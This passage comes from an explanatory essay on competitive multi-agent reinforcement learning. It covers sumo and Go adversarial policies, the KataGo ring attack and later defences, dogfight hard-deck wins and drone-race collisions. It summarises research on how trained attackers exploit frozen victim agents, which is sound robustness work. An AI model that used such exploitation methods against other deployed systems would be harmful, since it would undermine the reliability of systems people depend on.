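| 3 | +1 | –1 | 0 | 0 | only one agent is left | yes |
| 4 | +1 | –1 | +100 | –100 | only one agent is left | yes |

Fanti describes variant 1 as the least competitive and variant 4 as the most competitive, but agents killed each other most often in variant 1, though still less than once per episode on average. They almost always attacked when the opponent was in range, but they didn't go looking for each other. A kill neither earns nor loses points here, but the survivor keeps earning a point per step, has all the healing items to itself and no longer risks being attacked. This would be much the same motive as in Gathering, although Fanti did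 not vary the supply of healing items to test it.

In variant 2, a kill ends the episode, so the killer also stops earning points. Fanti used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes 200 more steps of survival worth (1 – 0.99^200) / (1 – 0.99), or about 87 points, when the agent decides whether to attack. An immediate kill forfeits those points and gains almost nothing. Consistent with this incentive, agents attacked constantly when nobody was near but almost stopped when the opponent came into range, and kills nearly vanished late in training. In variant 3, which adds boxes, agents attacked only when a box was within reach, and kills stayed close to zero.

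Variant 2 differs from variant 1 in when the episode ends and in the penalty for being dead. The ending probably matters far more, because the episode stops as soon as one agent dies and the penalty has no time to build up. The agents in variants 2 and 3, which Fanti calls "pacifist", simply had an interest in keeping each other alive. That interest may not last once the safe zone has almost gone and neither agent has many points left to earn, and Fanti suggests longer training might produce fights at that stage. Both agents also used the same neural network, so whenever one learned to spare its opponent, the other did too. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have stayed peaceful against a separately trained attacker.

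The outcomes in variant 4 were mixed. In some episodes one agent killed the other early on. In others the two ignored each other until the shrinking zone killed them, or an agent died sooner because it had wandered outside. Fanti's explanation is that a long life can earn more than the 100 points for a kill, so it is better not to fight early. This is true of the raw points, but discounting makes the two almost equal. Ignoring the single point for the final step, an agent that survives for T steps and then kills its rival gets

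100 · (1 – 0.99^T) + 100 · 0.99^T = 100

whatever T is. The reward therefore gives an agent that is certain to win almost no reason to prefer an early kill to a late one.

An agent that might lose has more reason to hold back. Suppose a fight is over immediately, and the alternative is 200 quiet steps followed by the agent's death. The quiet option is worth about 73 points, so attacking is better only if the agent expects to win nearly nine fights in ten. It might have those odds against a rival facing the other way, but not against one ready to hit back. This would help explain why only some encounters ended in a kill. Poor play may also have contributed, since these agents were also less reliable at staying in the safe zone and picking up healing items.

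Fanti also trained two teams of two. Under the same medium-competitiveness rewards that had produced pacifists, agents now almost always attacked opponents in range. One possible reason is that killing one opponent no longer ends the episode, so the killer's team can keep collecting rewards. Fanti notes that a teammate's death does not directly reduce the team's reward, so agents have less reason to learn to avoid fights. Kills still averaged less than one per episode. Many agents spread out across the map, possibly because they had learned that being near others was dangerous.

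### When one agent gives way

Two agents can end up with unequal rewards even when neither has a weapon. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two DQN agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid, starting face to face or at right angles. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a small penalty for each step, and a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side. Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that went straight was whichever one happened to find the reward first.

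Reddi and Vinnicombe observed which routes the agents settled on, and they rank the payoffs without giving numbers. Going straight past an agent that yields is best, yielding is second, and crashing is worst. Once one agent goes straight and the other yields, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. They compare it to Hawks and Doves, a model from biology in which aggressive and peaceful animals compete. They don't report collision rates or how many training runs ended this way.

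The straight-going agent takes the shortest route, which would be just as good on an empty grid, so calling it "aggressive" is a little misleading. Going straight isn't a forcing tactic, and the agent may not have learned anything about its rival's caution. Researchers could test this by replacing the rival with an agent that never yields and seeing whether the first agent still drives into it.

### A weapon that comes with the game

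Gathering and the survival arena both make attacking a basic action, so agents hardly need to discover it. These experiments therefore show when agents use a weapon but show little about how they would invent one. The sumo sidestep and the diagonal block in Pommerman are better examples of invention because the agents combined ordinary movements to make them, though there is less evidence about how often they worked.

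Agents had to learn some skills that were not built into the games, such as hitting a moving rival. Perolat and colleagues' game also has no action for guarding territory, so the agent that could tag had to combine moving and firing to keep others out.

Supplying a weapon may encourage its use even where there is little to gain. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Gathering and revised them over three rounds. All ten agents in a game ran the same program, and the only score the models saw was the average reward per agent, so taking an apple from another agent added nothing to it. Yet one program always fired when a shot straight ahead would remove another agent, chased agents that had already taken a hit, and fled when one more hit would remove its own agent. The models had a ready-made function for aiming the beam, which may have given them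 the idea of fighting.

When Gallego also gave the models measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. A measure called "peace" is a fairly strong hint, so the change may not reflect a better understanding of the game. The harvests barely differed, although Gallego argues that fighting wasted actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the programs, the ten agents together collected 3.47 apples per step without the extra measures and 3.53 with them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they collected 4.58 and 4.59.

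In one run, Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, which is the closest thing to a test of whether agents would invent another way to exclude rivals. The agents still had a reason to keep rivals off the apples, but they often used up the supply before the episode ended. The paper describes no substitute for the beam, such as standing in a rival's way, but the map was open, so an agent would have found it hard to block anyone.

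## Making an opponent fail by its own actions

In Gathering, agents have a beam that removes a rival. The simulated bodies that Bansal and colleagues trained have no weapon, so they have to bring an opponent down by moving their joints. They learned some of the moves one would expect of wrestlers. Other researchers later found that an agent facing these same bodies can win by lying down, because its opponent then falls over without being touched.

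### Shoving, blocking and ducking

Besides sumo and Run to Goal, Bansal and colleagues built two games in which the agents have different roles. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner receives +1000 for reaching a line and –1000 for failing. A blocker that stops the runner receives +1000 if it is standing at the end and 0 if it is on the ground. A blocker that lets the runner through receives –1000. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the successful side receives +1000 and the other side –1000. A successful defender receives another 500 for touching the ball and 500 more for staying on its feet.

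At each step t, the agents received a mix of the shaped reward s(t) and the reward R for the result:

r(t) = α · s(t) + (1 – α) · R

R counts only at the last step. The weight α falls linearly to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 in Kick and Defend.

In sumo, the shaped reward covers standing, effort, hard impacts and distance from the centre of the ring. It does not depend on how the opponent is doing, so the wrestlers had to learn from wins and losses that knocking someone over is useful. But the blocker's shaped reward rises with the runner's distance from its goal. Early in training, the blocker is therefore rewarded directly for holding the runner back, which makes its blocking a less impressive discovery.

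Choosing opponents from older versions also kept training balanced. When two ants in Run to Goal trained only against each other's newest version, one got ahead early and the other never caught up.

In sumo, the humanoids learned a stable stance and knocked opponents down with their heads. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. The researchers describe these moves, as they do the sidestep at the edge of the ring, but don't count how many falls each one caused.

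An agent trained in sumo, placed alone in a simulated wind, stayed up and inside the arena for 372 of 500 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind the gap narrowed, with the sumo agent lasting 123 steps and the walking agent 95. Competition had improved the agent's balance, at least against being pushed.

### Winning from the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat the agents that Bansal's team had released. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make a particular opponent, the victim, perform badly. The researchers froze the victim, so that it no longer learned, and rewarded the attacker only for the result of each game. The attacker could only move its own body, and could not see inside the victim's network or directly alter the victim's observations.

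When the victim's policy is frozen, its actions follow fixed probabilities in each state, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. This turns two-player competition into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, which is much simpler. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, 1.5 to 3 percent of the 680 to 1,360 million steps used to train the victims, and each took about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

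In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner lost its balance and fell without any contact. The attacker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues had changed the scoring so that the blocker wins whenever the runner fails, whether or not the blocker is standing. Under the original scoring, a blocker that stopped the runner while lying down would have earned 0, still better than the –1000 for letting the runner through.

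The attacker in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and it beat the typical victim more often than any normal opponent did. This result is less striking because opponents that moved randomly or not at all already won 30 to 50 percent of Kick and Defend games. They won less than 1 percent of the other games, so odd or inactive behavior alone doesn't explain the attacker's success there.

In humanoid sumo, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, since lying down would lose the match immediately. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did. The attack worked poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker with fewer joints has fewer ways to disturb what its victim observes, since 15 numbers describe the position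 of an ant's joints and 24 describe a humanoid's. But an ant's four legs also make it harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of joints.

### Blinding the victim

To check that the attacker won through what the victim observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. They also retrained a copy of the runner against a mixture of the attacker and the normal blocker. The blockers won these shares of their games in You Shall Not Pass:

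| Blocker | Original runner | Runner that cannot see the blocker | Retrained runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% | 57% |
| Attacker | 86% | about 1% | about 10% |

Blinding the runner makes it do worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but the attacker can then almost never beat it. This is the cleanest ablation of any case so far, because the attacker has the same policy and body in both conditions and stops winning once the runner no longer responds to its position. By the test in the first section, lying there is a forcing tactic, because it works only by changing what the rival does. The evidence is limited to one trained runner and the best of five attackers.

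The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks over 20,000 steps against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it, and used the model to calculate how probable the networks' activity was against other opponents. The attacker produced the least probable activity, which suggests that it pushed the networks into states that training had rarely produced. But an opponent moving at random produced activity almost as improbable and hardly ever won at You Shall Not Pass. Unfamiliarity alone was not enough to bring the runner down, so the attacker must have found particular postures that made it fall.

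Retraining the runner protected it against that attacker but made it play somewhat worse against the normal blocker. A copy retrained only against the attacker could no longer deal with the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The first attacker's trick, which needed no contact, no longer worked. The new attackers also lay on the ground, but they used their bodies as obstacles to trip the runner.

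### Getting KataGo to pass, then to lose a ring

The simulated humanoids were not very good at their games, so a stronger agent might be harder to disrupt. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to control more of the board than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both do.

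KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. These attackers had more access than Gleave's because they could query KataGo's network about any position and so predict its replies.

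The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. The attacker claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered in the area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally treat those stones as lost and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo was configured to use, they stay on the board, and an area containing them earns KataGo no points. KataGo passed as though it had won, and the attacker passed too and won on points. Against KataGo without search, this worked in 99.9 percent of games, after training that used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's own.

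This attack depends heavily on a scoring convention. The researchers stopped it with a rule that lets KataGo pass only when further play cannot change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But when the researchers trained against the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness.

In the second attack, as the page *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it, the attacker forms a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones from outside, leaving them in a ring with enemy stones on both sides. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring.

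The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a level well above the best humans. More search helped KataGo only slowly. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the unpatched KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14 percent of the computation spent on KataGo.

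The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from its game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. The attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against.

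Researchers don't fully understand why KataGo misjudges rings. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports a theory from David Wu, who created KataGo. He suggests that the network learned a way of counting a group's empty neighbouring points that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. The essay's author doubts this is the whole explanation, since KataGo can solve simpler problems involving space inside a group.

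### Defences, and how they have held up

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a newly trained version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

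In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they trained a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender, repeating this for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. KataGo at the time used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore miss the shape of a large ring.

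New attacks beat every defence. Wang and colleagues obtained the May 2023 result below, and Tseng and colleagues the rest:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
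| Defender after nine rounds | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that the attacks still work against a great deal of search. It can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers and the amounts of search differ.

The gift attack is the only one here that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group the attacker had lost comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule makes illegal.

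The defences did make attacks require more computation. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the nine-round defender, starting from a much earlier point. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, whereas the original ring attack had quickly generalized to deeper search against the undefended KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work from the research organisation FAR.AI, the new attackers also needed more computation than attackers of an undefended KataGo.

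Later work has concentrated on the network. Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the usual kind to recognize patterns that stretch across the board. Tseng and colleagues mention a similar hybrid that resisted a set of ring positions better than an ordinary network of similar size, though it was still vulnerable. KataGo released transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights since it switched. This is a customer's account of ordinary play, so it doesn't show whether the new networks resist the ring. The 2024 transformer program played ordinary Go at a professional level and still lost to it.

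Strength in ordinary play does not guarantee resistance to attack. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory, but said afterwards that he still wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with that handicap. Three years earlier, the researcher using the ring attack had beaten a KataGo bot while giving it nine stones. The gap between these results is very large, though the KataGo versions and playing conditions differed.

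### A hazard inside the opponent

The humanoid's fall and KataGo's lost ring resemble a crash into a wall because in each case the attacker gains by steering the victim into a region it cannot enter safely. Unlike a wall, a ring of stones endangers KataGo but hardly troubles a human amateur, so the attacker can create the danger without being exposed to the same mistake. The attacker's own expected loss, the term *qH* in the inequality from the first section, can therefore be close to zero.

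A fixed victim also keeps the probability of success, *p*, high, because an attacker that has found a weakness can use it in game after game, as with the diagonal block against Pommerman's scripted SimpleAgent. A victim that keeps learning can lower *p*. In the nine-round arms race, each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so an attacker would need a lot of computation to stay ahead of a victim that kept adapting.

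Many real systems don't adapt. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing the model also gives an attacker unlimited time to study it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is trying to learn how to exploit it, but didn't test any.

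Continued learning helps only if the victim meets the relevant situation. KataGo learned throughout its self-play, but its opponent used the same network and so presumably misjudged rings in the same way. Neither side had much reason to build a ring, or to find out that a ring was in danger. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and consider self-play a likely explanation.

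### Are these just robustness failures?

One can describe all these results without mentioning rivalry. On this view, a network trained on a limited range of situations makes bad decisions outside that range, and the attacker is a way of finding them. Wang and colleagues largely describe their attacks this way, as revealing blind spots that average performance figures didn't show.

Much of the evidence suggests that these attackers win by exploiting weaknesses in their opponents. The Go attackers lose to amateurs, so they are not winning through general skill, and the blinded runner beats an attacker that defeats the original runner. The ring attack also works on programs it was never trained against, which suggests a flaw in how such programs learn rather than a weakness specific to one pair of agents.

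Similar failures happen between partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) looked for weaknesses in agents that cook together in the game Overcooked. If researchers reward an attacker only for lowering a partner's score, it can sabotage the shared task, which reveals little about the partner. The paper's method instead searches for strategies that are sensible in themselves. It found an agent that relied on its partner moving clockwise around it and could not work with one that moved counterclockwise, an equally reasonable choice. Training against such partners produced more robust agents.

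A team can also fail without any deception. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one member of a cooperative team act at random could sharply raise the team's failure rate. A claim that an attacker manipulated its victim therefore needs a comparison with random behaviour, such as the one Gleave and colleagues provided.

The robustness view explains why the victim fails but not why the attacker behaves as it does. The runner has a flaw whether or not anyone exploits it, and the attacker learned to lie on the ground because it won when the runner fell. Both explanations can be true of the same game, but they suggest different remedies. A designer can repair the victim or stop rewarding the attacker when the victim fails.

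The attackers also came from an unusual kind of training, in which researchers froze a chosen victim and optimized a new agent against it alone. KataGo trained through self-play with a purely competitive reward, for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, but this did not remove the weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before they did.

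## Dogfights and drone races: when a rival's crash helps you win

In a dogfight, the ground endangers both sides, unlike a ring of stones in Go. In one series of simulated dogfights, a pilot won if the opponent dropped too low. In drone races, the hazard is the hard frame of a gate, and a racer gains if a rival hits it.

### A floor at 1,000 feet

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three AlphaDogfight Trials between late 2019 and August 2020. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one combat. The program from Heron Systems, a small company, won the final tournament and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

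Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and the runner-up, which they built at Lockheed Martin. An aircraft does damage whenever its nose points almost exactly at an opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage per second is

(3000 – d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet, so it falls from 1 at the shortest range to 0 at the longest. An aircraft that sinks below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck", loses all its health. The fight ends when either aircraft has no health left, or in a draw after 300 seconds. Under these rules, a rival's dive through the deck is worth as much as shooting it down.

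Lockheed's agent consists of several policies. One tries to get behind the opponent, and two others concentrate on shooting, one more aggressively than the other. A selector policy chooses ten times a second which of them flies the aircraft.

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of this agent. Each version played 100 games against each of three opponents: an early version called Agent 1 and the two shooting policies flying alone. That makes 3,900 games, and the researchers recorded how each one was decided. These are the totals for all 13 versions:

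| Opponent | Games | Won by gun | Won because the opponent hit the deck | Lost by gun | Lost by hitting the deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1,300 | 701 | 35 | 227 | 1 |
| Conservative shooter | 1,300 | 661 | 30 | 388 | 13 |
| Aggressive shooter | 1,300 | 741 | 21 | 339 | 16 |

In each set of 100 games, the opponent lost by hitting the deck between 0 and 6 times. Across all sets, 86 of 2,189 wins, or about 4 percent, came this way. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Agent 1 beat a copy of itself by 58 games to 18, when two copies that swap sides should finish about level.

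### Why so few rivals hit the deck

The rules of the contest rewarded a rival's dive, but Lockheed's training did not. The simulator's own reward counted only damage from the gun. The researchers added shaped rewards for getting behind the opponent, pointing at it and shooting it, along with penalties for being shot. They also penalized low flight, but only the agent's own:

penalty = 4 · [1 – S(h)], where S(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(–(h – 1300)/20))

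Here h is the agent's height in feet. The penalty is negligible at 1,400 feet, 2 points per step at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. The reward does not depend on how close the opponent is to the deck.

A rival's dive could still affect the agent's reward by ending the fight. The selector loses up to 1 point at each decision for pointing away from the opponent, so it avoids some penalties if the fight ends early. The policy that flies behind the opponent gets up to about 1 point per step for being there, and this reward stops when the opponent dies. Its incentive resembles the one in the survival arena, where agents spared each other because a kill ended the episode.

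Delay is another obstacle, because the researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 for every policy. The policies that fly the aircraft take 50 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 percent of its value in their training. The selector makes fewer decisions per second, so the same reward keeps about 37 percent of its value. If drawing a rival down takes ten seconds, the selector could perhaps learn to do it, but it can only choose among flying policies whose training gave them little incentive to start the maneuver.

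The tactic was also hard to use successfully against these opponents. Both shooting policies had trained with the low-flight penalty, and the researchers started some of their practice fights at low altitude. This training lowers *p*, the chance that the tactic works, in the inequality from the first section. An attacker that follows a rival down also starts losing points at about 1,400 feet, well before it is in real danger.

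One version of the agent had a selector trained without the low-flight penalty. It hit the deck in 3 of its 300 games (1%), compared with 27 of 3,600 (0.75%) for the other versions. These counts are too small to show whether removing the penalty had an effect, and the policies the selector chose from had all been trained with it.

### Forced down or flown down?

Many of the programs in the trials crashed without a rival causing it. Daniel Javorsek, who ran the event for DARPA, told Popular Science in *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet* that many agents in the first trial accidentally flew into the ground. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one of the four remaining programs still crashed three times on the last day of the final event.

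Pope and colleagues don't report what either aircraft was doing before a dive, but the share of wins that came from the deck hardly changed as the agents improved. The first six versions won 157 of their 300 games on average, and 3.6 percent of those wins came from the deck. The last seven won 178 on average, with 4.2 percent from the deck. A learned tactic might have accounted for a growing share, so these wins look more like the result of mistakes made at a steady rate than of a tactic the agents were getting better at.

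The one hint of forcing is Pope and colleagues' remark that an opponent which "forced a substantial amount of deck hits" would show that their agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. They don't describe how an opponent did this or how often. An aircraft under attack may dive to escape, whether or not its pursuer is trying to drive it down. To tell the two apart, researchers could fly the same opponent from the same starting positions against an aircraft that follows it but cannot shoot, and compare how often the opponent hits the deck.

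The human pilot, call sign Banger, made the clearest attempt to use the deck. After losing his first four fights against Heron's program, he took the fifth down to the minimum altitude, Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports. Benjamin Bell, the program's lead developer, saw this as an attempt to exploit a known weakness. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had hit the deck almost half the time when they were on the defensive, so the company made avoiding it the goal for the final. The program stayed above the deck and won the fifth fight too.

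Unlike the programs, the pilot could learn during the event. He tried something new after only four defeats because he could reason about how low altitude would affect his opponent. The attempt failed, so it is evidence that a competitor can think of the tactic, but not that the tactic works on a trained agent.

### Who turns away first

Heron's program won mainly by flying straight at its opponent, shooting, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. US training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart, but the simulation did not enforce them. Banger told Aviation Week that such rules build habits. He was uncomfortable flying where he might hit something, and he thought the program exploited that discomfort.

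Lockheed's agent had a similar weakness. In the final against Heron, it seemed to break off its attack inside about 800 feet while Heron's program kept coming. Pope and colleagues suspect this was because they had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten in training, which made long-term position more important than immediate damage. Their shaped reward may also have contributed. The reward for shooting fades below 1,000 feet, and only about 2 percent of it is left at 800 feet, while the penalty for being shot stays at full strength. This gave the agent a reason to turn away at the range where the contest's scoring made shots most damaging.

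A safety margin can thus be a disadvantage against an opponent without one. Heron's program flew in a simulator, so it risked only losing the game by coming so close. Real racing drones break when they collide. Two research groups have trained drones to compete in the air.

### A drone race with a bonus for being first

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of drones in simulation to race through gates, then used the finished policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. A drone receives 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It loses 2 points for a crash that puts it out of the race, 0.1 for lesser contact, and a small amount for turning hard.

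A rival's crash brings no points by itself, but it removes the only competitor for the bonuses. Both tracks have six gate passages per lap. Ignoring small penalties and discounting, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points, while one that trails for the whole lap earns 30. The trailing drone can therefore gain up to 80 points if its rival crashes at the start of a lap. The leader gains about 40 points from such a crash if it had an even chance of losing its place straight away, and nothing if it was certain to stay ahead.

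A crash of its own costs the trailing drone the 2-point penalty and the 30 points it would otherwise have earned on that lap. Suppose it tries a manoeuvre that takes out only the rival with probability *p* and only itself with probability *q*. With one lap left, the attempt is worthwhile if

80p > 32q

or if *p* is more than 0.4 times *q*. The drone could be twice as likely to crash itself as its rival and still come out ahead. Simply ramming the rival is less attractive because it often puts both drones out, in which case neither earns anything more.

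The drones trained together using independent PPO, each with its own policy, so both started out flying poorly and improved against an opponent of similar strength. An earlier course project, *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Pasumarti, 2025), instead trained a drone against a frozen opponent that already flew well. No version without a memory of earlier moments learned to overtake, including one that received a bonus for passing gates while ahead. Pasumarti suggested that these versions had too much experience of flying behind, and that self-play might help. The best version with a memory learned to overtake, and kept the lead after 4 of 8 attempts. Pasumarti and colleagues later reported that drones without such a memory overtook opponents, but the two projects also used different rewards and simulators, so the change of opponent may not be the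 reason.

The drones trained to win raced against three alternatives. Two had trained alone, one with a reward for progress towards the next gate and the other with the race reward. The third had trained with a rival and was rewarded for both progress and overtaking. The drones trained to win took an average of 91 percent of the simulated three-lap races, with 50 races per pairing. They beat the solo drone trained for progress in all 50 races on a figure-eight track and in 42 of 50 on a more complex one. Their worst results, wins in 62 and 66 percent of races, came against the other two alternatives on the figure-eight track without obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these results mostly to rivals that flew into their drone or behaved erratically.

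Real flights had the same problem. Each pair of drones raced three times, and all three races between the drone trained to win and the one trained for progress and overtaking ended in draws because of collisions. The second drone flew badly and consistently lost to every other opponent, yet the drone trained to win crashed twice against it while clearly ahead and once in a rush for the first gate. A rival can evidently bring down a better drone without any tactic, so here too, crashes alone are weak evidence that one drone forced another to crash.

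### A block at the gate

Pasumarti and colleagues report one case of blocking in a real race between two drones trained to win. The drone slightly ahead flew wide as it entered a gate, which pushed the other drone to the outside and into the gate's frame. A tactic of forcing rivals into hazards would look like this on real hardware.

But a wide path is also a normal way to take a corner quickly. Pasumarti explains in his course project that sideways acceleration limits cornering speed. This acceleration equals v²/r for a drone flying at speed v along a curve of radius r. With a fixed maximum acceleration, doubling the radius allows a speed about 41 percent higher. The leader might have flown wide for this reason and got in its rival's way by accident.

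The researchers compared the blocking flight with a flight against a drone that had already crashed, and they describe the second flight as clearly safer. This is close to the check that the definition of forcing requires, which is whether the leader would have taken the same line on an empty track. But they show only individual flights and don't report how many blocks occurred or how many rivals hit a gate.

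The drones also flew more slowly after a rival crashed. On the complex track in simulation, their mean speed was 5.9 metres per second against an active rival and 5.3 against a crashed one. Their speed at the final gate fell further, from 8.3 to 5.4. Slowing down makes sense because once the rival has crashed, the drone is sure to get the remaining bonuses as long as it finishes. This shows that rivalry affects how much risk the trained policy takes, but not that the drone tries to make its rival crash.

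### Four drones and a league

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four heavier drones at up to 22 metres per second. Each race is three laps of a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. A drone earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the next gate. At each step, 50 times a second, it also earns 0.01 points for being first of four, 0.0075 for second, 0.005 for third and 0.0025 for last.

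With these bonuses, a drone gains very little from a rival's crash. A race takes about 16 seconds, or 800 steps, so being one place higher for the whole race adds 2 points, compared with roughly 225 for flying the course. If the drone itself crashes, its race ends and it loses at least another point.

The researchers also put a price on closeness. When another drone is less than 0.2 metres away, a drone loses

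(λ · v + 1) · e^(–7 · (d – 0.1)/0.1)

points per step, where d is the distance in metres, v is the drone's speed in metres per second and λ is the proximity coefficient, set to 0.01. At 20 metres per second, the penalty is 1.2 points at 0.1 metres, where the simulator registers a collision, but only about 0.04 at 0.15 metres. At that speed a drone can earn 0.4 points per step from progress, so the penalty matters only over the last few centimetres.

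The main comparison concerns who the drones trained against. Single-agent policies trained alone and could not see other drones. In independent training, four drones learned together, each with its own policy. In fictitious self-play, a drone raced earlier versions of itself. In league training, it raced its own earlier versions three-quarters of the time and otherwise met a fixed pool of four single-agent and sixteen independently trained policies. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated races between mixed groups of four drones, and also raced each policy against copies of itself:

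| Training | Average lap in mixed races | Mixed races | Four copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | most not completed | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent | 5.02 s | safer than single-agent | about 60% of the race completed |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | about 80% completed | about 90% completed |
| League | 4.96 s | highest completion | about 90% completed |

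Collisions with other drones caused most of the crashes under all four methods, while gates and walls caused only a small share. However, a league-trained version without the network component that handles a varying number of rivals hit gates more often than it hit other drones, which suggests that processing information about rivals poorly can make a drone worse at flying the course.

Independently trained drones almost never collided with their training partners, because each had settled on a different path. When four copies of one such policy raced each other, they all tried to take the same path. The policy had learned to share the track with three particular drones, much as some of the sumo agents learned to beat only the type of opponent they had trained against.

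Geles and colleagues report that league training cut collisions by 50 percent compared with single-agent training. Their crash rates, averaged over races with one to eight copies, fell from 77.99 to 23.30 percent, a drop of about 55 percentage points, or 70 percent of the original rate. But the single-agent policies could not observe their rivals, so much of the improvement may come simply from seeing them. The comparison with fictitious self-play is a better test of whether training against varied opponents helps. The two methods were about equal with four copies, but league training held up better as more drones joined, completing 56 percent of the race with eight.

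Single-agent policies took the largest share of first places in the mixed races despite crashing most often. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that if only first place counted, a fast policy that ignores other drones might still be the better choice. Selecting policies by wins alone would then favour drones that endanger rivals they cannot see.

### Racing a human champion

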